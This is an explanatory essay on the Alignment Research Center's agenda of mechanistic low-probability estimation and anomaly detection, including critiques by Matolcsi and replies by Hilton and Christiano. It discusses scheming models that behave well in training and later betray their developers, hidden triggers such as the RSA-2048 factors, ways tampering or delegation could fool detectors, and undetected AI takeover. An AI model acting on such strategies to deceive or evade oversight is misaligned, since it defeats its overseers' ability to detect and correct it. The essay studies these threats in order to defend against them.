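In 2024 ARC took up low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. Developers could use such estimates in a simple training scheme. They would search for a distribution of inputs on which the model is likely to cause a catastrophe, then train the model to make catastrophes less likely on that distribution. This requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe. If it is one in a billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly contain no example, so the developers will have nothing to train on.

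Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose *C* reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding a catastrophe by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ attempts. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

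ARC found that methods using a model's internals could beat naive sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. Heuristic arguments now had a practical use and a baseline to beat. But it is easy to choose a poor measure of success for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. If one combination in a million opens the lock, someone can guess that none does, without doing any work, and be off by only one in a million. Such a guess would be useless for catastrophes, where we care about the error relative to the true probability.

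### Why a strange result should have an explanation

An estimator based on heuristic arguments will be wrong whenever it lacks an important fact. ARC is betting that there is always such a fact to find when the estimate is wrong. This is an instance of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no-coincidence principle", the belief that if a simple heuristic argument makes something look extremely unlikely and it happens anyway, there should be a structural reason.

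ARC's examples include reversible circuits, which shuffle their possible inputs without sending two to the same output. With three bits there are eight inputs and 8! = 40,320 ways to shuffle them, only one of which leaves everything in place. With ten bits there are 1,024! ways. If a large random-looking circuit returned every ten-bit input unchanged, we would look for a reason, such as its second half undoing the first.

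The computational version, from 2025, adds that the reason should be short and that an algorithm should be able to check it quickly. This turns a belief about mathematics into a claim about algorithms. But even if a short reason always exists, it may be very hard to find.

### The matching sampling principle

Later that year ARC adopted random sampling as its standard. Suppose *M*_θ is a network with weights θ, and we want its average output over random inputs *x*. If we run it on 1/ε² inputs and take the mean, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.1, 100 runs give a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation.

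The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that one can always do at least as well without sampling. In ARC's first version, every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every set of weights has an explanation π that is at most a constant times as long as the weights. Given the weights and the explanation, *G* should meet three conditions for every ε:

- It takes no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor.
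- Its squared error is at most ε² × Var(*M*_θ(*x*)).
- It is mechanistic.

ARC noticed that this version was too easy, because π could simply state the answer. It therefore split the input into a context *c* and the rest, *x*, and required *G* to estimate the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. The accuracy condition became

E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].

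A short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of possible contexts, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they do so in general. An estimator can still examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative.

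#### Counting prime factors

ARC illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). We want to know what share have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. λ is +1 for a number with an even count and −1 for one with an odd count. If *S* is the average of λ over these numbers, the share is (1 + *S*)/2.

Suppose we pick 1,000 of the numbers at random, factor them, and find that their λ values add up to 40. Sampling gives *S* ≈ 40/1,000 = 0.04, so the share would be about 52%.

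A mechanistic estimator can start by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values for different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 values we checked then give no information about the rest. The estimator adds up the checked values and treats the rest as summing to zero. This gives *S* ≈ 40/2³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and an estimated share of almost exactly 50%.

The typical error of sampling is about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the sum of the billion or so unchecked ones will typically be about √2³⁰ = 32,768 above or below zero. The error in the mechanistic estimate is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times smaller. Sampling would need about a billion draws to do as well. Almost all of this accuracy comes from the presumption rather than the factoring, since an estimate of exactly zero would have been just as good.

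The presumption could also be wrong. If 52% of the numbers had an even count, the mechanistic estimate would be off by 0.04. Factoring another million numbers would barely change the estimate, whereas sampling would soon reveal the imbalance. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but they haven't proved the independence assumption. ARC claims that if the presumption fails, some argument explains why, and that someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice.

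#### Matching sampling without beating it

The principle requires only a tie because some facts about a network may have no explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of those ten bits. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the 49% is just chance, so the estimator has to find it by checking cases.

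If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator can check 512 different settings and assume that the rest average one half. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. This is a modest improvement, and ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which should have far more structure to exploit.

ARC's stated condition is weak for rare failures. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million and the budget allows 1,000 samples. The typical error of sampling is then about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly thirty times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would meet the condition. ARC relies on the hope that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than the condition requires on trained networks.

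Nobody can yet disprove the whole principle mathematically, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC can test it on one family of problems at a time. If one algorithm does worse than sampling, that doesn't disprove the principle, because another might do better. If years of serious effort on a family produced no such algorithm, that would be evidence against the principle. By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that were competitive with sampling on several problems that don't involve training, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

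### From one neuron to a wide network

Most neural networks combine weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take one ReLU neuron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). If the weights are 3 and 4, the neuron outputs

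*h*₁ = ReLU(3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂).

The weighted sum is also Gaussian, with variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. We got this from the weights without running the neuron. The neuron's output has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the mean of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.29. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take about 85,000 samples.

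The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer Gaussian or independent. Add a second neuron, *h*₂ = ReLU(4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂), and a third that outputs ReLU(*h*₁ − *h*₂). The first two have the same average, so their difference averages zero. To estimate the third neuron's average output, we also need to know how much the difference varies:

| What we assume about *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Estimated average of the third neuron |
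|---|---|
| It is always equal to its mean, 0 | 0 |
| It is Gaussian, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are uncorrelated | 1.65 |
| It is Gaussian, with the correct covariance between *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 0.39 |
| Nothing (exact calculation) | 0.28 |

The second estimate is far too high because *h*₁ and *h*₂ usually rise and fall together, which keeps their difference small. Including the covariance removes most of the error, and the rest arises because the difference isn't really Gaussian.

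Cumulant propagation extends this calculation to whole networks. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher ones describe relationships among three or more variables that the covariances leave out. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and uses each layer's cumulants to approximate the next layer's until it reaches the output. It replaces ReLU with a polynomial that approximates ReLU well, because polynomials are built from sums and products, and there are rules for the cumulants of both.

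Tracking more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 variances and covariances and 2.8 million third-order cumulants, so much of the work is deciding which to keep.

### What ARC proved about wide networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but found the details needed for high accuracy only after adopting sampling as its standard. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the result, which ARC published in 2026. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. ARC considered MLPs of width *n* with Gaussian inputs and random weights, like those of a network before training.

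Running such a network once takes about *n*² operations if the number of layers is fixed, so sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². ARC proved that its algorithm reaches an error of the same order in time proportional to at most *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor of *n*. The theorem applies when ε² shrinks like 1/*n*ᵏ for some *k* of at least 2. At a width of *n* = 256, *k* = 2 corresponds to the accuracy that sampling reaches with about 65,000 samples.

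For any fixed depth, the algorithm must therefore beat sampling once the network is wide enough. The theorem does not give the required width, so ARC also ran experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations.

ARC's algorithm did even better on rare events. Drawing *N* samples reveals almost nothing about an event whose probability is well below 1/*N*. With a similar number of operations, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* with a relative error under 30%. This is the most encouraging result for safety because it avoids the problem with always answering zero.

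ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This didn't work better than ordinary training, but it showed that one can train against a mechanistic estimate. In principle, developers could then train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never appears in the training samples.

The main limitation is that these networks are untrained. The algorithm starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the simplest departures from them, whereas training can make specific, complicated departures important. The computation it needs also scales poorly with depth. ARC counted arithmetic operations rather than measuring running time, and its code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

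### Deeper networks and an open contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected others could improve on its methods. In May 2026 it opened a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions. Entrants write an algorithm that receives the weights of a random MLP and estimates its neurons' average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC admitted that its own methods break down in deeper networks, but it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

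The first main phase tested that expectation on networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times the depth of the warm-up, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The published entries don't support it so far. The participant jamesrahenry compiled *A technique census of Phase 1* from public write-ups with help from a language model. It reports one entrant's measurements of an ARC algorithm that tracks cumulants up to the third order. In those measurements, the algorithm's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32 layers, where the algorithm was also unstable. The best published entries mostly ran the networks on carefully chosen inputs.

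*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so an estimator can account for the input's length exactly and needs to average only over directions. The entry used 66,048 fixed, evenly spread directions instead of random ones. Its score, which rewards low error and low compute use, was 4.2 times better than a sampling reference's.

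It isn't clear whether this method counts as mechanistic. The directions aren't random, so it passes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rough test of avoiding random sampling. But it runs the network on some inputs and treats them as representative of the rest, which ARC's working rule forbids. ARC will have to make such judgements itself, since it awards a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea and says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

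The published entries may not show what is possible, because the leaders had errors roughly a hundred times lower but hadn't explained their methods when jamesrahenry wrote the census. Those errors were close to the noise in the organisers' own reference values, so it was unclear whether the leaders had found a better technique or partly fitted the public test. The contest has no final result yet. Its second phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). Wider and shallower networks should suit ARC's methods better.

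Even if sampling wins this contest, ARC's theorem will still hold, because it concerns networks of fixed depth as the width grows. ARC hasn't solved the case in which depth grows in proportion to width. But it planned to handle random networks before trained ones, and a win for sampling would mean that the work on random networks, the easier step, is less complete than the theorem suggests.

### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

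The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Because it uses ReLU, its possible inputs divide into a few regions, and within each region the output is a simple weighted sum of the two numbers. ARC checked the regions one by one and found two where the weights should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, and ARC used it to calculate this error rate as about 1/(2π × 2,048). The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

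ARC also uses what it calls "surprise accounting" to test whether an explanation is complete. This method adds the surprise in the facts that the explanation takes from the weights to any surprise that remains afterwards, then compares the total with the amount of selection that training applied. For this model the total was about 40 bits, most of it from the two nearly equal pairs of weights. ARC thought training had plausibly applied about as much selection, so it felt fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

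Checking every region doesn't work for larger models, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For a model with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. This method roughly matched sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the model.

ARC got stuck on a model with 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. The model reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number exceeds it. The others compute the largest number with one entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it needed 22 neurons. ARC couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to the ones in its own design, and most of the other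 11 have dense connections that are hard to separate. Small errors in ARC's approximations also matter more for the more complicated neurons.

ARC therefore can't explain the model's 95.3% accuracy by calculating it from the weights, at least not as efficiently as it can measure that accuracy by testing. Readers have since described more of the circuit, partly by watching how the neurons behave, but for ARC's purposes they would have to derive those patterns from the weights. ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major breakthrough. GPT-5.6 can easily do the same tasks, so explaining all of it presumably requires being able to explain a 432-parameter network first.

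### The planned route to an aligned model

If ARC can build estimators for trained networks, it wants to use them during training. In the plan that the Alignment Research Center published in 2026, developers would record structure as training adds it to the model and turn it into advice for an estimator. They would use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that probability. The plan has five parts, and ARC has made very uneven progress on them:

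1. Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network. The result on wide random networks belongs here.
2. Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice. ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compressed description of the network, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The researcher who described the plan says that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".
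3. A way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which don't follow a known formula.
4. Something to align the model to. This would be a mathematically defined function, even a very slow one, that scores the model's outputs or their effects. The researcher calls it the most neglected part of the agenda.
5. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which is optional but could help to distinguish a good outcome from a convincing fake.

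The third part seems to conflict with the ban on sampling, because how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice can't be deduced from a model's weights and has to be estimated from samples. ARC is willing to learn about the world this way as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. It argues that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us and may have optimised them to fool us, whereas nothing has optimised the world to do either, unless someone has poisoned the data.

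This can also make better use of data. Suppose the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0, and we want the average of ReLU over it. Averaging ReLU over *T* samples gives an expected squared error of about 0.34/*T*. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, and calculate the average of ReLU from that estimate and the known variance, the error is about 0.25/*T*. ARC hopes for larger gains from more complicated distributions, but it has spent very little time on them.

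### Why ARC wants to watch training

Results in cryptography suggest that we can't always leave training alone and analyse only the finished weights, though that would be more convenient. Most cryptographers believe that "indistinguishability obfuscation", a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. ARC's plan says that the scrambling hides everything about a program except its inputs and outputs, but this stronger guarantee is known to be impossible for some programs. Even the weaker guarantee is a problem for ARC, because a simple program may have structure that makes its average output easy to calculate, and scrambling could leave no practical way to find that structure again.

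A neural network is also a program, so somebody could in principle scramble its weights in this way. There is no evidence that ordinary training does this. But ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it can't assume the trained weights will be readable.

However, training adds this structure piece by piece, so if an observer records each piece as it is added, nobody has to recover it later. ARC therefore has a second version of its principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that monitors it as it runs, takes at most a constant factor longer, and produces the advice that the estimator needs. If explaining took exactly as long as training, developers would spend about twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

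Watching training also reveals luck that might not be visible in the finished weights. Suppose training generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The chosen network's structure may not explain its strange output, but an observer would have seen the selection and could give the estimator that information.

The observer should also learn whatever the model learns. Suppose a model discovers that a new chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and no human knows this. If this goes into the advice when the model makes the discovery, the estimator can account for it when calculating the risk of a plan that uses the chemical. ELK's reporter was supposed to tell people about such discoveries in words, but here nobody has to understand them as long as the estimated risk goes up.

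ARC hasn't yet demonstrated this on a realistic network. In 2025 it was working on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final set of weights. ARC believed an observer could collect the necessary advice during training, but it was still looking for an efficient way to turn that advice into an estimate.

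## Checking that the intermediate target still leads to safety

Researchers can reach an intermediate target and then find that nobody can use the result to make an AI system safer. David Matolcsi looked for problems of this kind in ARC's plan. He did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt the plan, and then published three posts about its obstacles. ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its work.

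In the plan Matolcsi criticised, an automatic process would build an explanation of a model's behaviour during training, guided by a loss function that measured the explanation's quality. Developers would then feed the explanation to an algorithm for mechanistic anomaly detection or low probability estimation, and ARC hoped that either would solve ELK and expose deceptive models. Matolcsi had the impression that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success. He gave it about 0%, though he thought some useful technique might well come out of the work.

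### Facts that the model can't explain

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, so nobody could derive it from the network's weights. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, and anyone explaining GPT-2 has to assume it. But if researchers could assume anything, they could also assume that a model behaves well when people ask it to, which would be useless because a deceptive model also behaves well in tests. ARC needed a way to accept the fact about Obama while still requiring a reason for the good behaviour.

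In 2025 ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line between such facts. It would give the process a fixed share of the training compute, to use first on whatever was most important and easiest to explain. Matolcsi worried that the process could use up its share working out things the model never learned, before it reached the deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. By most standards, an explanation that derived both from gravity would be better than one that listed them separately, so a loss function that rewards good explanations might push the process into rediscovering Newton's theory. Discoveries like this could take any amount of compute.

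A commenter replied that ordinary training already handles a similar problem. Gradient descent memorises some facts and compresses others without anyone specifying which, so perhaps a well-designed loss function could do the same for explanations. Matolcsi answered that training is easier because it only has to produce a model that predicts well, and a scheming model can do that. The search for explanations has to reveal the scheming even when this doesn't improve prediction, while ignoring countless other facts that don't improve it either.

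ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose developers have a weaker, trusted model that can judge any action correctly given enough time. It is too slow to check everything, but developers might use its verdicts to find which parts of the stronger model need explaining. Matolcsi doubts this in his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), and gives an example from chess. A fast neural network often picks the same move as an exhaustive search of the game, but the two work so differently that he can't imagine matching parts of one to parts of the other. If developers can't match them, they can use the search to find the right move but not to find which parts of the network to examine.

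### False alarms

Anomaly detection is supposed to flag a camera that shows the diamond for an unusual reason. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. Nothing like this happened in training, so the camera shows the diamond for a very unusual reason, but the AI has done what its owner wanted. Other ARC researchers agreed that such an outlandish case could cause a false alarm. Matolcsi feared that a slightly different drilling machine would be enough to cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm to try.

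ARC had seen the problem from the start. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a detector whose training data contains no attempted robberies. If the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering. False alarms are acceptable if people can check them, but the vault's owner wants a detector because humans may not recognise tampering, so looking at a flagged case may not show whether the alarm was false.

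ARC suggested comparing two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, their readings agree because both sensors respond to the diamond. That explanation still holds when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason, which the explanation from training need not include. A detector that checks why the readings agree could therefore accept the defence and flag the fakes. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

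Another proposal tests for tampering by deleting half the actions from an AI's plan and checking whether the predicted videos still agree. If the AI was honest, the videos may show an empty vault, but they will all show the same thing. If it was tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but described a case that ARC acknowledged as a weakness. A robber tries to take the diamond and tamper with every camera, and an honest AI prevents both. With half of the AI's actions deleted, the robber reaches only some of the cameras, so the videos disagree and the AI appears to have been tampering.

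A detector could also miss a real betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power, and it later turns on its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover a battle between nanobots, it may also cover the betrayal. ARC hoped in 2022 that the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world in training, but with its strategy in a betrayal. Without a definition of an anomaly, nobody can tell whether a detector would pick up that difference.

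Researchers can test detectors on simpler cases. ARC suggested training a network with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, and checking whether a detector can recognise inputs that set it off. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried many detectors on a set of language models and found that some could distinguish anomalies well on some tasks. This supports the idea that a model's internals contain useful clues. It doesn't show whether a detector could separate nanobots from tampering, because researchers who set up the anomalies themselves know which cases to count as false alarms.

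### Probabilities too small to notice

Matolcsi's third post, *Low probability estimation*, asks whether ARC could estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the chance is two in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can work it out from the model unless the model has learned it.

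ARC answered that an estimator only has to know as much as the model does. Matolcsi found this reasonable but thought it would make the estimates much less useful for predicting accidents, since a model probably has no idea how often people will provoke it into odd behaviour. A scheming model may well have some idea of when it will get a chance to strike. But extracting that belief from a model that wants to hide it would require a solution to ELK, which is the problem the plan is meant to solve.

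Developers could still train the model to lower the estimated risk, even if they don't trust the estimate as a probability. Hilton's talk, also called *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers could handle this case by including prompts dated 2032 in the training inputs.

Matolcsi takes a harder example from Christiano, in which the model waits until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor today. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but developers can't put them in a prompt. Each factor should have about 300 digits, so a random guess would have less than a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being right. Even a very good estimator would have errors far larger than that probability, so training against its estimates probably wouldn't change the model's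 plan. ARC agreed that it would need a more sophisticated method, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

He also doubted that the estimates would work in easier cases. His example was the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". He thought there were too many unlikely routes to that ending for anyone to add up their probabilities reliably. The experiments he had seen weren't encouraging either. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compared two approaches on small language models. One was inspired by ARC's ideas and extrapolates a probability distribution. It did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output.

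That comparison doesn't settle much about deliberate triggers, because no search would find the factors of RSA-2048 either. ARC has since estimated the probabilities of very rare events well in wide random networks. This weakens Matolcsi's complaint that ARC had almost no results, but he was asking about trained language models.

### An AI that delegates

We expect to find food in a shop, even without knowing where the staff buy it, because they are fairly competent and it is their job to fill the shelves. Matolcsi calls this a teleological explanation, meaning one that relies on somebody's goals. He doesn't see how a short explanation of a world full of people could avoid relying on goals.

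Explanations based on an AI's goal are dangerous when we are deciding whether to trust it. "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, so the cameras will show one" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that fakes the video. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work, because knowing their goal doesn't tell us how they will achieve it. Delegation also defeats the test that deletes half a plan. If the AI pays one crew to fake every camera, deleting that payment leaves all the cameras accurate, so their footage still matches.

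### Hilton's defence and concession

Jacob Hilton replied in 2025, speaking for himself rather than for ARC. He thought the best case for ARC's research was its intermediate goal of a formal framework for heuristic arguments that researchers could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, just as a complete mechanistic account of a network would be. In his view, anomaly detection and low probability estimation show that applications are possible, and ARC might later replace them with others. Hilton agreed that Matolcsi had presented several serious problems fairly, including false alarms, tiny estimates and empirical regularities.

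Matolcsi asked Hilton to name an application that would avoid empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic one could, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs. If another neural network generated those inputs from random noise, that network would have to learn from real data, so explaining it would involve empirical regularities again.

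Hilton still preferred to work out what a heuristic explanation is before dealing with regularities, because he expected regularities to be easier to study afterwards. But he came to think ARC should work on both at once to some extent. His fallback may be a good reason to do the research, but "useful for something" is very hard to refute. Someone who relies on it should at least name one use and say what it requires, as Hilton did in answer to Matolcsi's question.

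### Christiano's answers in 2026

After returning to ARC, Christiano gave bolder answers. ARC was once willing to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. He agreed that this was worrying, because someone could then leave a model's honesty unexplained too. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, an estimator should calculate that figure more accurately than playing many games would.

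This removes the need to draw a line inside a computation. If ARC fails to explain a chess program, it can't excuse the failure by calling the program's behaviour an empirical regularity. But ARC has to explain much more at the first step. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks.

He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide how much explanation each behaviour deserves. He writes *G*ₘ(*X* | π) for an estimate of a quantity *X*, made with an explanation π and a computing budget *m*. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of roughly the same size, built up during training, that describes all the structure the network has learned. π leaves out details with no structure, which the estimator handles by using a larger budget. A very specific question may need extra advice, up to about as many bits as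 it takes to state the question.

If such an explanation exists and an algorithm can find it, the explanation no longer has to leave out deception to make room for the model's other quirks. This again moves the difficulty to the first step. Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them takes little more work than finding the behaviour.

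The third change is that developers would learn facts about the world from data in the usual way, by predicting things, and take those facts as given when they analyse the model. For example, they might learn that a calculator gives correct answers. If the model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, they can record both facts without deriving gravity. They couldn't so easily record that the model always behaves well, because the learning process would be biased towards simple facts, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which takes only a few parameters to store. A rule that selects exactly the inputs on which a particular model behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself.

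That deals with the crudest way to cheat, but the allocation problem returns because developers still have to choose which facts about the world to learn. If they leave out a fact that the AI has learned, their estimate may miss a danger that the AI can detect. Christiano admits that this problem remains and that ARC has worked on it less. He feels fairly confident about it, and expects that if ARC fails here, it will probably have failed on purely computational systems too. He also grants that the changes make the whole agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to earlier steps. But they make it easier to find out whether the agenda works, because researchers can test an explanation of a chess program without first agreeing on what counts as a fact about the world.

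On delegation, Christiano mostly agreed with Matolcsi. An AI that builds a successor has an alignment problem of its own and may fail to solve it. ARC would offer it the same good methods it would offer human researchers, but doesn't promise that every later system will be aligned. This narrows ARC's promise without solving the problem, and it doesn't exclude the case of an AI that pays people to fake the video, because their tampering is part of the present system's plan. An estimator might predict the tampering if it had learned enough about how hired people behave, so this case now depends on the step that learns facts about the world.

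These answers don't deal with the nanobots or RSA-2048. Anomaly detection still has no mathematical statement, and the researcher who described the Alignment Research Center's plan in 2026 says he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. As in 2025, there is therefore no algorithm to settle the dispute about false alarms.

### Deciding what to align the model to

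The same researcher says that ARC has recently spent very little time on what a model should be aligned to. The target he finds most plausible is an AI that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The results must be good in the user's later judgement, and the AI must not manipulate the user into approving. He suspects that ARC's tools could train such an AI if they work at all, but expects that nobody will be able to test this for years. Anomaly detection may therefore be more necessary than the plan suggests, unless someone finds another way to check whether a world that looks good really is.

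A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raised a more basic objection, that no fact inside a model settles whether it is aligned. An employee who follows an instruction to the letter might be helpful or negligent, depending on why the manager gave the instruction, whether circumstances have changed, who else is affected and whether there was time to ask. A complete account of the employee's brain would leave some of this out, just as a complete account of a network's arithmetic wouldn't show which differences matter to people. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could help to check narrower rules, such as never taking an irreversible action without confirmation.

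Christiano made a relevant proposal while answering a question about chess. An estimator would give a chess program a lower chance of winning in games where it isn't trying to win, because not trying is one cause of losing, but it would never report that the program isn't trying. Developers could similarly ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though nobody has defined a takeover for the estimator.

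The commenter is right that the model doesn't supply the standard, but it doesn't have to, because the investigators do. Almost any investigators would agree that something had gone wrong if there were a coup, and takeover is the outcome ARC most wants to prevent. The proposal helps much less with the employee, because reasonable investigators might disagree about whether the literal reading was negligent.

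It also fails if an AI takes over so skilfully that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants, but calls the approach "far from bulletproof". Anomaly detection was supposed to provide a way to refer to the causes of what we observe, such as the diamond itself rather than its picture, and Christiano says someone will eventually have to find one.

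### How to audit an indirect plan

Matolcsi's criticism and the replies suggest a procedure that would work for other indirect research too.

1. List every link between the research result and a safer system, including links that somebody else is supposed to supply. Note which ones are necessary and which are alternatives. In the map of its research that ARC drew in 2024, an arrow means that solving one problem should help to solve another, but some problems need all their parts solved while others need only one. If a plan loses one of two alternatives it can continue, but it can't lose a necessary link.
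2. For each link, write down what evidence would show that it had failed, preferably before doing the work.
3. Look for circles, such as a method for solving ELK that first has to extract a hidden belief.
4. When someone answers an objection, ask whether the difficulty has gone or has moved to another link, and change the list to match.
5. Check which links a stated probability of success covers. Christiano's estimate of about 10% covers finding explanations for trained models, extending them to real data and making sufficiently good estimates. His list of goals doesn't include deciding what to align a model to.

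For ARC's plan as it stood in 2026, the second step might produce a table like this:

| Link | Evidence that would count heavily against it | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm can find explanations for trained networks | Years of serious work on AlgZoo's larger models without matching sampling | ARC more or less understands a few of the smallest models |
| Developers can learn facts about data separately | Estimates work for chess programs but repeatedly fail for models trained on human text | Little work |
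| Estimates reveal failures too rare to sample | Researchers hide triggers in trained networks and the estimated risk doesn't rise | Good results on wide random networks |
| Someone can specify which outcomes to avoid | Models can arrange disasters that no imagined investigation would uncover | Little work |
| Developers can afford the method | Explaining a model costs many times as much as training it | No demonstration on a realistic network |

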